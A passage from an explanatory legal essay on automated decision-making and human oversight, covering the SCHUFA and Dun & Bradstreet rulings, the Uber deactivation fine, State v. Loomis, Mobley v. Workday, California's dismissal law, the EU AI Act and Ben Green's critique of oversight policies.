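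The Court took the conditions of Article 22 in turn, first reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score on its own. To establish the effect on the person, the Court relied on the German judges' finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If a bank "draws strongly" on a score, the score counts as a decision, and the agency may produce it only under one of the article's exceptions.

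The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might owe it to her but generally couldn't provide it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. It also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what other companies do. If banks began to weigh every file carefully, the same calculation would stop being a decision, even though SCHUFA had changed nothing. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score can be a decision at all, and the Court relied heavily on the German judges' description of what banks do.

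"Almost all cases" is also an imperfect measure of reliance on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, and 100 of the 1,000 have strong evidence in their favour that the score left out. If the bank refuses 95 of those 100, it is probably treating the score as decisive. If it refuses only 70 of them, its clerks are weighing other evidence, even though total refusals are still 970.

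HMRC denied using automated decision-making on the grounds that staff suspended Child Benefit by hand. The Court's reasoning would have made that position harder to defend, because HMRC's flag seems to have mattered at least as much as a SCHUFA score. However, UK courts don't have to follow CJEU rulings made after Brexit.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how much different data would have changed the result could be. This is like rerunning Smart Check with one address instead of three.

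Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then balances the two sides' interests. Glenn Rodriguez had no such procedure available when he disputed his COMPAS score. The ruling gives people much of the causal explanation that Vredenburgh thinks they are owed, but only if the decision counts as automated.

### The fine on Uber

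The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

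The findings cover 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers whom it suspected of fraud, and drivers with low customer ratings could permanently lose their accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the outcome to a "complete absence of human intervention". Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber also failed to inform the drivers properly. Uber rejects the decision and says it will appeal, so a court may still reduce or cancel the fine.

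If the regulator is right that nobody took part in the deactivations, this was an easy case under Article 22. Amsterdam's court of appeal decided a harder one in 2023, when drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud challenged their dismissals. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so the decisions still counted as automated. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, because a dismissed driver can't see what the reviewer did.

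The regulator's fine came six years after the drivers complained, and it does not compensate them. An EU directive on platform work should protect such workers earlier. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### A risk score in a sentencing decision

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so Eric Loomis had to use his constitutional right to due process to challenge the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. He argued that he couldn't examine the formula because it was secret, and that the score described a group of similar offenders although he was entitled to an individual sentence.

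The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but it limited how judges may use risk scores in sentencing. A judge may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the authorities can supervise an offender safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

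The court also required each COMPAS score to come with written warnings to judges that the developer keeps the weights secret, that the scores rely on group data, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. The warnings also state that some studies had raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

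"Determinative" could mean that a score settles a decision by itself, or that it decides the matter when a judge's other reasons leave her undecided. A score that never changed a decision would be useless, so the court presumably meant to forbid only decisions that rest on the score alone. That rule is hard to enforce, because a judge who was undecided between probation and prison can usually find other reasons to support either.

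The judge who sentenced Loomis said that he would have passed the same sentence without the risk score. He may have been right, but people can't easily tell how much a number has influenced them after they have seen it. A judge could record a provisional sentence before opening the risk report, as Agudo and colleagues had their volunteers do with ratings of guilt. This would at least show whether the judge changed the sentence after reading the report.

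### Rejected applicants and dismissed employees

American discrimination law can apply to an automated assessment whether or not a person also took part in the decision. Under the disparate impact rule, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify the practice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

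SCHUFA made a similar defence, and the court responded to Workday much as the CJEU had responded to SCHUFA. In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. She let one applicant argue that the software could screen out disabled people by picking up signs such as medical leave. But she dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the claimant had not asked permission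 to add it.

Two weeks later the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on the age discrimination claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). So far the court has decided only which claims can proceed, and nobody has proved that the software discriminated. If the claimants prove discrimination, an employer couldn't defend the screening merely by showing that a recruiter clicked "reject".

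A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces its text.

The law also covers decisions that rely "primarily" on an automated output. A human reviewer must then corroborate the output, and the employer can't use it if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice with the name or details of someone to contact, and can ask for a description of the data about them.

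The law's weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer because his faulty scanner recorded only 40 items an hour. The scanner's records will confirm the flag. His supervisor might know about the fault, but the reviewer may ask her and doesn't have to. Robert Williams's line-up had a similar flaw.

Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law. Putting the burden of proof on the employer is valuable because the law doesn't define "primarily". But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although the authorities can also seek punitive damages in court.

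Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier bill also covered hiring and independent contractors. The new law therefore does not cover a job applicant like Mobley or a driver who works as a contractor.

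### Rules that are changing

The EU's AI Act covers many decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses, because several of its duties apply even when a person makes the decision with help from software. Its high-risk category includes software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on welfare benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Article 26 requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

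Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness alone is a modest remedy. The article is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, requiring two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police. A second check would help if one reviewer was careless, but it would help less in a case like Williams's, because the same resemblance could mislead both reviewers.

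Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. A claimant could use this right even if a caseworker had made the final decision, provided the decision significantly affected her and she considered it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both wanted to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The EU adopted the AI part of the omnibus package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26. It is less clear whether it covers Article 86, because that article is in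 a different chapter but depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which the EU has also postponed.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. It would keep the existing exceptions, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a lender with 20 loan applications a day would struggle to argue that it needs to leave the decisions entirely to software. Under the proposal, it would no longer count against the lender that a clerk could have decided them.

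In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects that companies could justify automation simply because their business model depends on it. A lender could reply that applicants like quick answers and could still ask for a person afterwards, but that again leaves it to the applicant to object.

The proposal is not yet law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider GDPR changes on 21 October 2026. Talks with the Parliament will begin once MEPs have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

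The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on solely automated decisions. Organisations can now make them on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell the person about the decision and let her comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make further rules about what that means.

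### What counts as a real review

Regulators were trying to define meaningful involvement well before the UK Act. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines under the GDPR that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives similar advice, and adds that reviewers should weigh the recommendation against other factors. California's privacy regulator has its own definition, in rules that businesses must follow from January 2027.

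| Rule | Information | Competence | Power to depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection guidelines | All relevant data | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change it |
| UK regulator's guidance | The tool's inputs and other factors | Competence to disagree | Authority to go against the recommendation |
| EU AI Act | Knowledge of the system's limits | Competence and training | Authority to disregard or override the output |
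| California privacy rules | The output and other relevant information | Knowing how to interpret the output | Authority to change the decision |
| California dismissal law | Data behind the output or other evidence | No specific requirement | A ban on using an output the reviewer can't corroborate |
| *State v. Loomis* | Warnings about the tool | Left to the judge | Other reasons must support the sentence |

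None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. If a claimant's file takes 15 minutes to read, a caseworker with eight hours a day for reviews can read 32 files properly. If her office sends her 100 a day, she has less than five minutes for each. Even if she were well trained, had the entire file and were free to reject any flag, she would have to accept most flags without finishing the file. An office could report how long its reviews take, although a slow review can also be careless.

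The conditions also depend on one another. HMRC's temporary staff would have gained little from either payroll records or training alone. Similarly, experience was little help to Dutch officials who received a risk score without reasons.

Meeting all four conditions still doesn't guarantee a good review. Detroit's detectives, for example, had the time and power to look for other evidence about Robert Williams. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues suggested a further condition, that overseers need suitable intentions. A caseworker who loses her bonus if she overrides too many flags has a reason to agree with them, and the law can give her the authority to override them without removing that pressure.

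An office could test a reviewer directly by mixing flags it knows to be wrong into her ordinary cases and making sure that her decisions on them never take effect. If she caught only 4 of 50, the office would have trouble calling her involvement meaningful. It should also include some correct flags, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50.

### Whether oversight rules protect poor tools

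Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, doubts that oversight rules can work as intended. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. He argues that all of them assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

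Green's more troubling claim is that such rules can make a poor tool look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about secret weights or racial bias by pointing out that an official has the last word. This reduces the pressure to fix the tool, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the tool's vendor can blame the official. Green sees *Loomis* as an example. The court knew of serious doubts about COMPAS, but it let judges keep using the tool and relied on them to account for its faults.

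Green would require institutions to show that a tool is suitable before anyone uses it. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public could then review these claims, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Adams-Prassl and Huq also favour controls on the whole system, but unlike them, Green would make evidence about the human reviewer a condition of using the tool.

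Later field research suggests that Green's view of human oversight is too pessimistic, at least for some offices. Colorado's child protection teams seem to have made better decisions with a score than without one, although most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse when they overrode their tool. Green's proposal fits both results because it would require each agency to test its own arrangement. But the Colorado trial took 17 months, and a small town could hardly repeat it for every tool.

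Another reply is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers should decide what they want a person in that role to do, such as protect someone's dignity, justify a decision or slow it down. A caseworker who rarely spots a wrong score may still be able to listen to a claimant and explain what happened. Green could answer that a sympathetic official with no power to help may only make a bad system easier to accept.

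Institutions can fail as well. Robodebt got through both Cabinet and an Ombudsman's investigation, and Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applicants even though its Participation Council opposed it. Democratic approval may also do little to protect benefit claimants if most voters never expect to claim benefits. Green's approach would work better if the people assessed had a formal say and the reviewers could obtain the agency's records themselves.

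A tool that passed such a review would still flag some honest people. An office that adopted Green's proposal would therefore need staff with the time and authority to restore a family's payments while it investigated what had gone wrong.
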